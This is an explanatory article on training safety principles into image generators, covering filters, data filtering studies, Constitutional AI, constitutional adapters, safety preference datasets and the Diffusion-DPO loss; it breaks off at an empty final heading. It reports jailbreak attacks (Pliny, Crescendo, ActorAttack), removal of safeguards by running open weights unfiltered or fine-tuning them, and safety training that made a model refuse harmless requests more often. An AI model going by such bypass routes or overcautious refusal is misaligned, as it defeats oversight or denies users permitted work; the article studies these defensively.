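# Training safety principles into the weights of image generators, and the cost in image quality, diversity and prompt fidelity

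## Image generators, runtime filters and safety fine-tuning

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion made these generators widely available when it was publicly released for download in August 2022. Other examples are Midjourney, FLUX and Qwen-Image. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. These collections contain pornography, gore and hateful pictures, so a network trained on them can produce new pictures of the same kinds.

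Once a model exists, its developer has two broad ways to prevent that. A runtime filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before the model runs, or the image afterwards, and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Safety fine-tuning trains the finished model further, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that its images follow a set of safety principles without an added filter. Some developers write the principles down and derive the training examples or rewards from that text. Such a text is called a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method for training language models.

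Safety fine-tuning changes weights that the generator also uses to make harmless pictures. Those pictures may be uglier, less varied or less faithful to their prompts than pictures from the base model, the generator before safety fine-tuning. Researchers have measured this decline mostly on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, so its size on current models is much less certain.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

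Given the prompt "three green bottles on a wooden table", the generator first passes it to the text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, or embeddings. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, this is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, padding short prompts to the full length. These vectors are the only information about the prompt that the rest of the system receives.

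The denoiser then makes the picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, a skill it acquires from damaged images. In training, the developer takes an image in compressed form, z₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step, when zₜ has hardly any noise, to almost 0 at the last, when it is almost all noise. The denoiser receives zₜ, the step number t and the caption's embeddings c, and training adjusts its weights so that it predicts the added noise ε as accurately as possible.

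To draw the bottles, the generator runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise, and the denoiser predicts the noise component. The generator removes part of that noise, then repeats the prediction and removal some tens of times. At every step, cross-attention layers inside the denoiser connect each region of the picture to the vectors of the prompt. This helps apply "green" to the bottles rather than the table, though it sometimes fails. After the last step, a decoder turns the compressed result into pixels. A different random seed gives different starting noise, and so a different picture of three green bottles.

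Many newer generators, including FLUX.2, are rectified flow models. Their network predicts the direction of a straight path between noise and image instead of the noise. The text encoder, the repeated steps and the role of the embeddings stay the same.

A denoiser that works only as described so far follows its prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance is the usual remedy. During training the developer blanks out the caption for a fraction of the images (10% for Stable Diffusion v1.4), so that the network also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. When the model is in use, the denoiser makes both predictions at each step and the generator combines them:

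ε̂ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. With w = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference, so the pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less from seed to seed. A common setting for Stable Diffusion v1.4 is 7.5. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, a generator with 32 billion parameters, gives sample code with 50 steps and a scale of 4. That model has had extra training, called guidance distillation, so that it produces the guided prediction without a second run of the network.

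If c describes something forbidden, the bracketed term points towards it, and reversing the term's sign makes it point away. Several safety fine-tuning methods train the denoiser to make the reversed prediction on its own.

### Data, weights and filters

A developer can make an image generator safer before, during or after the training of its weights. Before pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer can remove unsafe images from the data. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, a paper on safety fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) object that this filtering is expensive at scale and hard to extend to rare or new kinds of content. Filtering also cannot fix a gap found in the finished model unless the developer pretrains it again.

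After pretraining, the developer can change the weights of the text encoder, the denoiser, or both. Training all of them takes a lot of compute, so many projects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold 12,288, about 2% of that.

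At runtime, a filter can examine the prompt or the finished image. Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, a classifier built on CLIP that checks for sexual content. A related method, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a term to the guidance formula that steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. Like a filter, it leaves the weights unchanged. A major advantage of filters is that a harmless image that passes the check is exactly the one the base model would have made, so they affect harmless prompts only through false alarms. The developer of a hosted service can also replace a faulty filter without retraining the generator.

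All of this assumes that the developer controls the computer on which the model runs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them with no filter, or with code that omits the safety term in the guidance. Kumar and colleagues point out that output filtering leaves the underlying generative distribution unchanged, so anyone with direct access can still generate the unsafe images. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a company blog post, adds that a developer cannot recall every copy of a released model after discovering a flaw in it. Safeguards trained into the weights are therefore the only ones that necessarily come with every copy of an openly released model.

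That does not make them a secure one, because the same user can train the weights further, and a LoRA lets them do so with less computing power. In the blog post, the company concedes that its safety evaluation could not directly measure resistance to such changes, though it expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. Developers can also withhold the weights, at least for a time. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images* reports that this newer model launched without downloadable weights, with open versions promised for later in the year.

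Even a filter that nobody can remove may have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter exists. The proof uses specially constructed models and does not cover image generators.

### The conflict, and the measures of its cost

Developers ordinarily want a generator to do what the prompt describes. Kumar and colleagues write the usual goal of reward-based training as

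J(θ) = E[r(x, c)]

the average reward r over prompts c and the images x that a model with weights θ makes from them, where r rises with image quality and with the match between image and prompt. Nothing in this goal distinguishes a request for bottles from a request for pornography. If the training prompts include unsafe ones, maximising J makes the model better at unsafe images. For an unsafe prompt, following the prompt and following the principles lead to different pictures, and safety fine-tuning has to make the match worse on purpose.

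A poor match between image and prompt therefore doesn't count against a model when the prompt is unsafe. Safety training does damage when it worsens the results for harmless prompts, especially those that share words or visual features with forbidden ones. A model that has learned to avoid nudity should still be able to draw a swimmer, a marble statue or a page from an anatomy book, as well as unrelated subjects such as three green bottles. A model's utility is how well it serves harmless prompts, which covers image quality, diversity (how much the images vary across seeds and prompts) and prompt fidelity (whether the objects, counts, attributes and relations in the prompt appear in the image).

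A handful of measures recur in the literature:

- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features that an image-recognition network computes for each set; lower is better.
- CLIPScore is the similarity between the embeddings of an image and its prompt under CLIP; higher is better, and some papers multiply it by 100.
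- TIFA is the share of questions derived from the prompt ("how many bottles are there?") that a vision model answers correctly from the generated image.
- GenEval is the share of images, over 553 short prompts, that show the right objects, counts, colours and positions according to an object detector.
- I2P, Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to draw unsafe images from a model; researchers report how many of the resulting images a classifier flags.
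- The attack success rate is the share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still yield an unsafe image; lower is safer.

Neither FID nor CLIPScore catches everything a user would notice: FID can miss visible defects, and CLIPScore is weak on counts and positions.

### What clean training data achieves

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested whether clean pretraining data makes a model safe, which would remove the need to alter its weights afterwards. They trained the same generator many times on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. The generator was PRX, a rectified flow model with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. FLUX and Midjourney models had generated the 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard, a classifier with nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of these images (1.2%) as unsafe. The team removed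 the flagged images to obtain a 0% dataset and duplicated them to reach 5% and 9.6%.

Each finished model then drew 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts spread evenly over the nine categories. For quality, each drew another 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The results for the four full-size datasets were:

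| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 28.1 | 0.261 |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 27.9 | 0.260 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 28.0 | 0.261 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 27.7 | 0.260 |

The share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe images in the training data, and most of the rise came at low shares. The fitted curve levels off at about 27% unsafe outputs, and half of the rise has happened by the time unsafe images make up 1.2% of the training data. Users with safe prompts would notice no difference between the models.

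The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million (9.6%), the unsafe rate was 26.2%. When they put the same images among eight million, it was 20.6%. Longer exposure did not explain the difference, since doubling the training time at a share of 0.6% raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

The team found no measurable loss from filtering. FID and CLIPScore barely change across the models in the table, and ImageReward, a learned estimate of human preference, stays between −1.23 and −1.19 for every model. This is weak evidence about stronger generators. ImageReward scores that far below zero suggest that all the models produced rather poor images, the filter removed only 1.2% of the data, and none of the three measures closely tests whether an image has the right number of objects in the right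 positions.

The gain in safety was also modest. Compared with the original data, filtering produced a drop of 4.5 points on adversarial prompts, or about a fifth. The team reports a drop of about ten points, from 28.2% to 18.3%, but its baseline is the dataset with added duplicates. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it. This is plausible because a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can compose a humiliating scene entirely from ordinary elements.

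The model still produced unsafe images when 0% of its training images were labeled unsafe. Because LlavaGuard might have missed some, the team trained another model only on images that four classifiers all passed as safe. Its unsafe rate was still 13.6%. Replacing the synthetic images with 1.5 million real ones from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard, raised the rate to 23.1%. Using SafeCLIP, a safety-trained text encoder, lowered it to 9.6% on the synthetic data.

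The revised version of the study points to the denoiser's ability to compose unsafe pictures from individually safe elements as the source of the remainder. The first version, *How Training Data Drives Unsafe Image Generation* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), had mainly blamed the text encoder, but removing the "unsafe" direction from the embeddings did not lower the rate (15.6% before, 16.8% after). If the revised explanation is right, filtering individual training images cannot remove the problem, which strengthens the case for changing the weights after training.

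Later training can also undo part of the benefit. Fine-tuning the 0% model on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe images raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so more of them registered as unsafe. Across 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe rate on the researchers' prompts rose by about six percentage points a year, and they offer the same explanation, among others. Results from Stable Diffusion v1.4 may therefore understate how much safety fine-tuning has to do on a newer model.

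All these rates depend on the classifier used. The four classifiers gave the 0% model rates from 9.2% to 19.3%, although they agreed on the order of the full-size models. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, a company that supplied some of the study's computing power.

### What developers state about their own models

Black Forest Labs describes its safety practice fairly fully in the FLUX.2 [dev] card. The company filtered the pretraining data for several categories of sexual material and for known child sexual abuse material, the latter with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit. It then carried out "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" against abuse through text prompts and uploaded images. Outside testers attacked intermediate versions, and the company fine-tuned again based on their findings. The company says a final outside evaluation, using about 2,800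 prompts across the models compared, found its model more resilient than leading open-weight rivals.

This fine-tuning targets two kinds of unlawful image, child sexual abuse material and intimate pictures of real people without their consent, whereas the Friedrich study covers nine categories. A model could do very well on those two and still draw gore or hateful scenes on request. Black Forest Labs does not rely on the weights alone. The repository includes filters for prompts and images, and the licence requires users to run filters or review the output by hand. The company may contact known deployers at random to check, but someone who intends to misuse the model might ignore the requirement.

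Stability AI is much less specific in the general safety statement of its model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page reproduces. The statement mentions "safety mitigations that are intended to reduce the risk of certain harms" but names no technique and gives no result. It recommends that developers run their own tests and add further measures to suit their use.

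The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records how much developers disclose about their models, found neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper for FLUX.2 [dev], and it describes the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large card as mainly information on running the model. Black Forest Labs writes in its model card that the safety fine-tuning works by "inhibiting certain behaviors and suppressing certain concepts", but doesn't name the training method or the examples. The card also includes no comparison of the model's output on harmless prompts before and after safety fine-tuning, so the cost in quality, diversity and prompt fidelity is unknown outside the company, even though this is one of the best-documented industrial cases.

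## From written principles to training examples

An image generator's denoiser learns only from images, their captions and numerical scores, so developers must turn a written rule such as "do not degrade people" into training examples or rewards. Researchers solved this problem earlier for language models, where both the rule and the output are text.

### Constitutional AI

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Developers at the time usually paid people to compare pairs of answers, then trained the model on their choices. For judgements about harm, Bai and colleagues replaced those people with a language model that applied 16 short written principles.

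The researchers began with a model trained to be helpful even with harmful requests. Suppose a user asks it how to get into a neighbour's wifi network, and it drafts a reply that names a suitable app. The researchers give the draft back to the model with an instruction, based on one principle, to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model writes a critique, for instance that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy. They then instruct it to rewrite the reply without those faults, and the new version advises against the plan and explains why. The researchers repeated critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random each time.

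The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, teaching it to produce a revised answer from the original request without first writing a draft or critique. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model stayed useful for everything else.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another language model received both answers and a principle, and chose the better answer in a multiple-choice format. Its probabilities for the two options became the label. The researchers trained a preference model on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model gave each answer a score r, and training adjusted the scores so that σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, matched the labelled probability that answer A was better than answer B. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned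 model to write answers with high scores.

The principles appear in the instructions for critique and comparison but never in the finished model's input, so they affect the model only through training examples and scores. But because the examples are text, they can include the reasons for a rule as well as the behaviour it requires.

### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compressed a constitution into a very small set of added weights. They first trained on harmful requests, contrasting refusals with successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but the result worked poorly on jailbreaks it had not been trained on. They then switched to documents that show good behaviour in difficult situations and contain no harmful requests.

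The training examples were based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which is about 34,000 tokens long. Claude Opus 5 extracted 40 principles from it, invented situations that test each one, and wrote conversations and short stories in which an AI follows the constitution. It also scored these documents, and the researchers discarded the weaker ones. This left 1,960 conversations and 16,321 stories, or 45 million tokens.

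Lowet and Kurzeja trained two kinds of object on this text. One was a LoRA of rank 4 with 212,992 weights, for a language model of about four billion, Qwen3.5-4B. The other was a set of steering vectors, which leave the weights alone and change the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes text. At each layer, the activation h becomes

h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

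where v is the learned direction and α the strength. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the size of the push depends on the text that the model is processing.

Fine-tuning on any synthetic text also changes a model's style, and it can weaken its existing safety training. To isolate the effect of the principles, the researchers ran the same process on a made-up handbook about careful work, which covers topics such as mistakes and thoroughness but no ethics. They then subtracted the handbook's LoRA from the constitution's:

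ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

The subscripts stand for constitution and control. The model runs with weights W + αΔW, so its operator can adjust the strength α without retraining. The subtraction helped considerably against attacks spread over a conversation. The constitution's LoRA alone lowered the success rate of one such attack, ActorAttack, by 15 to 22 percentage points, and the difference ΔW lowered it by 29 to 48.

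When the handbook's LoRA was used alone, one family of jailbreaks, called Pliny, succeeded 37 to 44 points more often. Fine-tuning on safe pictures had a similar effect in the study by Friedrich and colleagues.

The table gives the changes for the subtracted versions, in percentage points, as ranges over three random seeds.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B alone | Change with LoRA | Change with steering vectors |
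|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny jailbreaks that succeed | 56.0% | −54.4 to −56.2 | −12.2 to −51.4 |
| Crescendo attacks (whole conversation) that succeed | 99.2% | −15.8 to −34.3 | −3.5 to −28.2 |
| ActorAttack attempts (whole conversation) that succeed | 95.0% | −28.5 to −47.8 | −28.2 to −53.3 |
| Leaks of embarrassing information by an email agent | 39.3% | −33.1 to −38.9 | −34.6 to −38.5 |
| Compliance with harmless requests, XSTest | 95.0% | −7.1 to −34.6 | −11.3 to −31.5 |
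| Compliance with harmless requests that look toxic, OR-Bench-Hard | 23.6% | −5.0 to −12.8 | +8.3 to −18.8 |
| Coding tasks solved | 45.8% | −18.6 to −21.9 | −6.3 to −10.4 |
| Correct tool calls | 78.3% | −7.7 to −17.6 | −7.2 to −18.4 |

With the LoRA, the Pliny jailbreaks almost stopped working. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from an innocent topic, still succeeded about three times in four. Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, averaged over seeds and the two tests, and describe the costs as moderate. That understates the LoRA's effect on coding, where the model lost nearly half of the tasks it could solve before. Three LoRAs trained on the same corpus with the same recipe cut compliance on XSTest by 7, 16 and 35 points, so a constitution doesn't determine how cautious the resulting model will be. Claude models wrote the documents and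 also graded the jailbreaks and refusals, although the researchers checked a sample of the jailbreak grades by hand.

Image researchers use the same kind of LoRA, but they can't use the 16,321 stories directly, because the stories contain no images for a denoiser to learn from.

### What changes for images

Stable Diffusion and similar diffusion models cannot write a critique of a picture, revise the picture in response, or give a reason for refusing, so they need the principles in another form. Some newer systems, such as Show-o, produce both text and images and might be able to do some of these things.

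A developer can replace a principle with a list of harm categories and collect prompts for each. Another option is to pair each unsafe prompt or image with a safe counterpart, which plays the role of the revised answer in Constitutional AI. A developer can also have a judge model compare or score finished images. The judge is often a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its instructions can include written definitions of what is forbidden, so this method can preserve more of the principle's original wording than the other two.

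Of the three datasets described next, one started from a list of harmful concepts, one from a collection of hateful posts and one from a list of offensive words. None started from a written constitution.

### Pairs written by a language model

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CoProV2, a dataset of paired safe and unsafe images for training generators. They started with 723 concepts that a language model had generated in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal). For each concept, another language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, wrote captions of at most 15 words that had to contain the concept and be "offensive, violent, or NSFW in all circumstances". The same model then rewrote each caption without the harmful content. Finally, the team generated an image from each caption, using the image generator they wanted to make safer.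 This produced 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

A language model usually refuses an unsafe request, and the nearest equivalent for an image generator would be a black picture or a warning sign. Liu and colleagues tried both as the preferred image, but a harmless picture of a similar scene gave safer results.

The main quality check measured how often the unsafe prompts produced unsafe images. Two image classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, flagged 43% of the images from CoProV2's prompts, compared with 23% for CoPro, an earlier dataset built on the same concepts, and 36% for the human-written I2P. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of the images from supposedly unsafe prompts still passed the classifiers. Some of those are presumably unsafe images that the classifiers missed, and others are probably harmless. The process is fully automatic and always treats the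 image from the rewritten caption as the better one.

The instructions that Liu and colleagues gave the language model blur the line between safe and unsafe captions. Their examples of unsafe captions for the concept "gun" include a silver gun gleaming on a table in a moonlit room, an image that could appear on the cover of a crime novel. They list children playing with toy guns and an anti-war graffito with a gun in it as captions to avoid, because they are not offensive enough. The dataset therefore leaves out much of the borderline material from which a generator could learn that a gun is sometimes acceptable. Elsewhere in the paper, the team recognizes that context matters, noting that a kitchen with knives is safe but a scene of someone threatened with a knife is not.

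The rewriting step has a similar problem. The paper describes the safe caption as the unsafe one with minimal changes in meaning, but the model's actual instruction was to turn the core idea into "a very positive statement", even if the result was the opposite of the original. A caption about a street fight might become one about a street party, and the two images would then differ in far more than the violence.

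### Pairs sorted by people and vision-language models

*DETONATE*, by Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues, covers hateful images about race, gender and disability. The team took posts from two public collections of hate speech, kept those that contained certain slurs and other keywords, and used the posts themselves as prompts. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney generated ten images per prompt. Vision-language models of the LLaVA family labelled each image as hateful or not, and two people independently did the same. From every group of ten, the team took a non-hateful image as "chosen" and a hateful one as "rejected".

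Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 between people and models. This is high, partly because the team made the task easier by considering only explicit hate that a viewer can recognise without knowing the prompt. This excluded pictures that look innocent but become insulting next to their captions, and stereotypes that viewers would recognise only if they knew the history behind them.

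Both images in a DETONATE pair come from the same prompt, so nobody had to write a safe version of a hateful post. But the chosen image is simply one in which the hate did not appear, and it can also differ from the rejected image in composition, style, quality and possibly the generator that produced it. A model trained on such pairs, for instance with DPO-Kernels, the method introduced with the dataset, could learn those differences too.

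The dataset's size is unclear. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues describe about 25,000 prompts with one pair each, yet they give the total as about 100,000 pairs. Several pairs per prompt would explain the difference but contradict their description. They also report testing on 25,000 held-out prompts, about as many as they describe in the whole dataset.

### Pairs that differ in one word

Recent generators can draw legible text, including slurs on a shop sign. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, built ToxicBench to measure this and train against it. They used Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text, to help collect 437 offensive words, and GPT-4 to supply a harmless word of similar meaning for each. They put the words into 218 prompt templates, such as a little panda holding a sign. The 337 word pairs for training produce 73,466 pairs of prompts, and the 100 for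 testing produce 21,800.

The images in each pair match much more closely than CoProV2's. The researchers save the generator's intermediate activations as it draws the picture with the offensive word. They reuse those activations when it draws the harmless version, so the panda, the sign and the background stay almost the same and only the lettering changes.

The team used the pairs for supervised safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce a given safe image in response to an unsafe prompt. Unlike in ordinary training, the noisy input and the target come from different pictures: the input from the offensive one, x⁻, and the target from the harmless one, x⁺:

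L = ‖ w(t) · [ f(x⁻ₜ, t, c⁻) − x⁺ ] ‖²

f is the model's estimate of the finished image, c⁻ is the embedding of the offensive prompt, and the weight w(t) emphasises the stages at which lettering becomes legible. The model thus learns to change course while an offensive word is taking shape. The researchers trained a LoRA only in the few attention layers that earlier work had linked to writing. When they trained all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3 that take in the prompt, offensive words changed far less.

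The effect was measured by counting the character edits between the requested word and the closest match that text-recognition software found in the image. This number should be high for offensive words and low for harmless ones.

| Model | Offensive words, before → after | Harmless words, before → after | CLIPScore × 100 on harmless prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.84 → 5.47 | 2.27 → 4.34 | 91.4 → 85.1 |
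| DeepFloyd IF | 1.85 → 6.57 | 1.67 → 5.45 | 89.6 → 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.11 → 7.80 | 2.35 → 7.10 | 82.2 → 71.4 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, the method made harmless words harder to read as well as offensive ones. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 78.7% to 26.6%, and of deliberately misspelled ones, which were not in the training data, from 76.4% to 11.5%. Recognition of harmless words fell from 83.4% to 55.4%, which suggests that the model partly learned to render text badly in general. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues call this effect moderate and conclude that their method preserves harmless content, but a drop this large would probably matter to anyone who needs legible text, such as a sign-maker.

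The loss function may be one reason, because it covers only offensive prompts and so doesn't reward the model for writing "road" when a user asks for "road". Bai and colleagues mixed helpful answers into their training data for this reason.

### Which principles the examples cover

*T2ISafety*, a benchmark for image generators, gives a fuller list of what a set of safety principles might include. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety*, derived it from regulations, among them the EU AI Act, and from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Midjourney and Google. It has three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness), which they divide into 12 tasks and 44 finer categories. Set against the 12 tasks, the three training datasets cover the following:

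| T2ISafety task | CoProV2 | DETONATE | ToxicBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | yes | no | written words only |
| Hate | yes | race, gender and disability | written words only |
| Humiliation | yes, as harassment | where it is also hateful | written insults only |
| Violence | yes | no | no |
| Illegal activity | yes | no | no |
| Disturbing content | yes, as shocking content | no | no |
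| Public figures, identity documents, intellectual property | no | no | no |
| Balance of gender, age and race | no | no | no |

Privacy is missing from all three, although it could be taught with pairs: a recognisable politician in one image and an unknown person in the other. Fairness is harder. As Li and colleagues define it, fairness concerns proportions. If a prompt asks for "a person who is attractive", the people in the images should be spread evenly over genders, ages and races. They measure the deviation from an even spread over n groups as

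(log n − H(P)) / log n

where H(P) is the entropy of the observed shares. The result is 0 for a perfectly even spread and 1 if everyone belongs to one group. For two genders, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.53. No single image is unfair by this measure, so nobody can label one image of a pair as the fair one. A developer would need a training signal that depends on many images at once.

### How far to trust the judges

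Li and colleagues found that vision-language models, though inexpensive to use for labelling, were unreliable across a broad set of categories. They collected 68,000 images and had two people label each one as safe or unsafe and name the category, with a third person settling disagreements by majority vote. They then tested models on a held-out part of the data using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images found and has a maximum of 1. On toxicity, GPT-4o scored 0.470, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.429 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.135. LlavaGuard, the classifier on which Friedrich and colleagues mainly relied, scored 0.400. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

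LLaVA-NeXT, from the same family as DETONATE's annotators, scored 0.0 in the T2ISafety test. The contrast with DETONATE's kappa of 0.86 is most likely due to the fact that DETONATE's models had to recognise explicit hate of a kind specified in advance, while the models in the T2ISafety test had to find the right category as well as the right verdict. A high agreement score on a narrow question is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge would apply a whole constitution.

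Li and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on their human-labelled images, which raised its overall score from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to its architecture and loss added another 0.020. The finished judge, ImageGuard, scored 0.779 on toxicity in their own test but between 0.683 and 0.704 on three datasets from other teams. Another classifier fell from 0.942 on its own team's data to 0.175 on a set of real photographs. A judge reflects the definitions used by the people who labelled its training data, so a developer who uses it to enforce new principles will partly be enforcing those definitions instead.

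### One principle, step by step

Suppose a constitution contains this invented principle: "Do not produce images that humiliate a person, because they can be used to hurt the people they depict. Images that inform about such treatment or oppose it are acceptable." A process like CoProV2's would turn it into training data as follows.

1. **Category.** The principle becomes "harassment". The reason for it and the exception are gone, since a category name has no room for either.
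2. **Concept.** A language model lists harmful concepts for the category, among them "bully". Forms of humiliation that no concept on the list captures will not appear in the data.
3. **Unsafe prompt.** The language model writes a caption around the concept. One of CoProV2's is "A group of bullies surround a terrified girl in the locker room." The caption doesn't state who wants the picture or why, so a school that needs it for an anti-bullying poster looks the same as a pupil who wants to torment a classmate.
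4. **Safe counterpart.** The language model rewrites the caption, perhaps as "A group of friends surround a laughing girl in the locker room" (an invented example). The boundary disappears here, because the instruction asks for something very positive. The generator gets no example of a sad but acceptable picture, such as a teacher comforting the girl afterwards.
5. **Image pair.** The generator draws both captions. The images differ in the girl's expression, and probably also in the poses, the lighting and the colours. Nothing in the pair identifies the difference that made one of them unacceptable, and only a large number of varied pairs can average out the irrelevant ones.

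A training pair could restore the exception if its prompt mentioned the poster and its preferred image were the frightening scene. CoProV2 cannot contain such a pair, because its preferred image is always the one generated from the rewritten caption.

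## Training on pairs of safe and unsafe images

A training pair labels which of two images a generator should be more likely to produce for a given prompt. The denoiser only predicts noise, so developers need a loss that uses this label to correct its predictions. The safety fine-tuning methods AlignGuard, SC-DPO and DPO-Kernels all build on a loss called Diffusion-DPO.

Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, developed this loss to make pictures more attractive and more faithful to their prompts, not to make them safer. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which users of a web application had picked the better of two generated images. On a standard set of prompts, human judges preferred the fine-tuned SDXL to the original 70% of the time.

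### From a preference to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also comes from work on language models. It replaces the separate preference model and reinforcement learning of Constitutional AI with a single stage of training, and its derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here r is the reward for image x and prompt c. The distribution p_θ describes the images that the model in training draws for a prompt, and p_ref describes those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible distribution is

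p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

Images with a high reward become more likely than before and images with a low one less likely, while Z(c) keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β · log[p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β · log Z(c)

An image's reward therefore depends on how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so Z(c) cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for preferences, σ(r⁺ − r⁻), gives a loss that needs no separate reward model:

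L = −log σ( β · log[p_θ(x⁺ | c) / p_ref(x⁺ | c)] − β · log[p_θ(x⁻ | c) / p_ref(x⁻ | c)] )

A language model can compute the probability of an answer directly, but a diffusion model would have to sum over every denoising path that could produce an image, which is infeasible. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a bound that involves only one denoising step at a time. Each step follows a normal distribution, whose log-probability depends on a squared error, so the probabilities can be expressed in terms of squared errors in the predicted noise. As an approximation, they added noise to the finished images instead of retracing the model's own denoising paths.

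In practice, a training step works as follows. The developer takes a pair, picks a random noise level and adds noise to both images. The trained model and the reference model each predict the noise in each image, which gives four squared errors e. The loss is

L = −log σ( −s · [ (e⁺ − e⁺_ref) − (e⁻ − e⁻_ref) ] )

where + marks the preferred image, − the rejected one, and s is β multiplied by the number of denoising steps and a weighting factor.

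Suppose the model's error on the safe image is 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the reference model, and its error on the unsafe image is 0.15, compared with 0.13. The model has improved by 0.02 on the safe image and got worse by 0.02 on the unsafe one, so the difference in square brackets is −0.02 − 0.02 = −0.04. With s = 50, the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.127. Before training, the two models were identical, so the difference was 0 and the loss was −log σ(0), or about 0.693.

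The size of β determines how far the model has to move. At s = 50, a difference of −0.04 lowers the loss to 0.127 and reduces the pull on the weights to about a quarter of its initial strength. At s = 5, the same difference lowers the loss only to 0.598, and reaching 0.127 would take a difference of −0.4. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the original. Wallace and colleagues found that β values between 2,000 and 5,000, which already include the number of steps, worked well. If the weighting factor is 1, a difference of only −0.001 gives a loss of 0.127 when β is 2,000.

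### A lower loss with worse images

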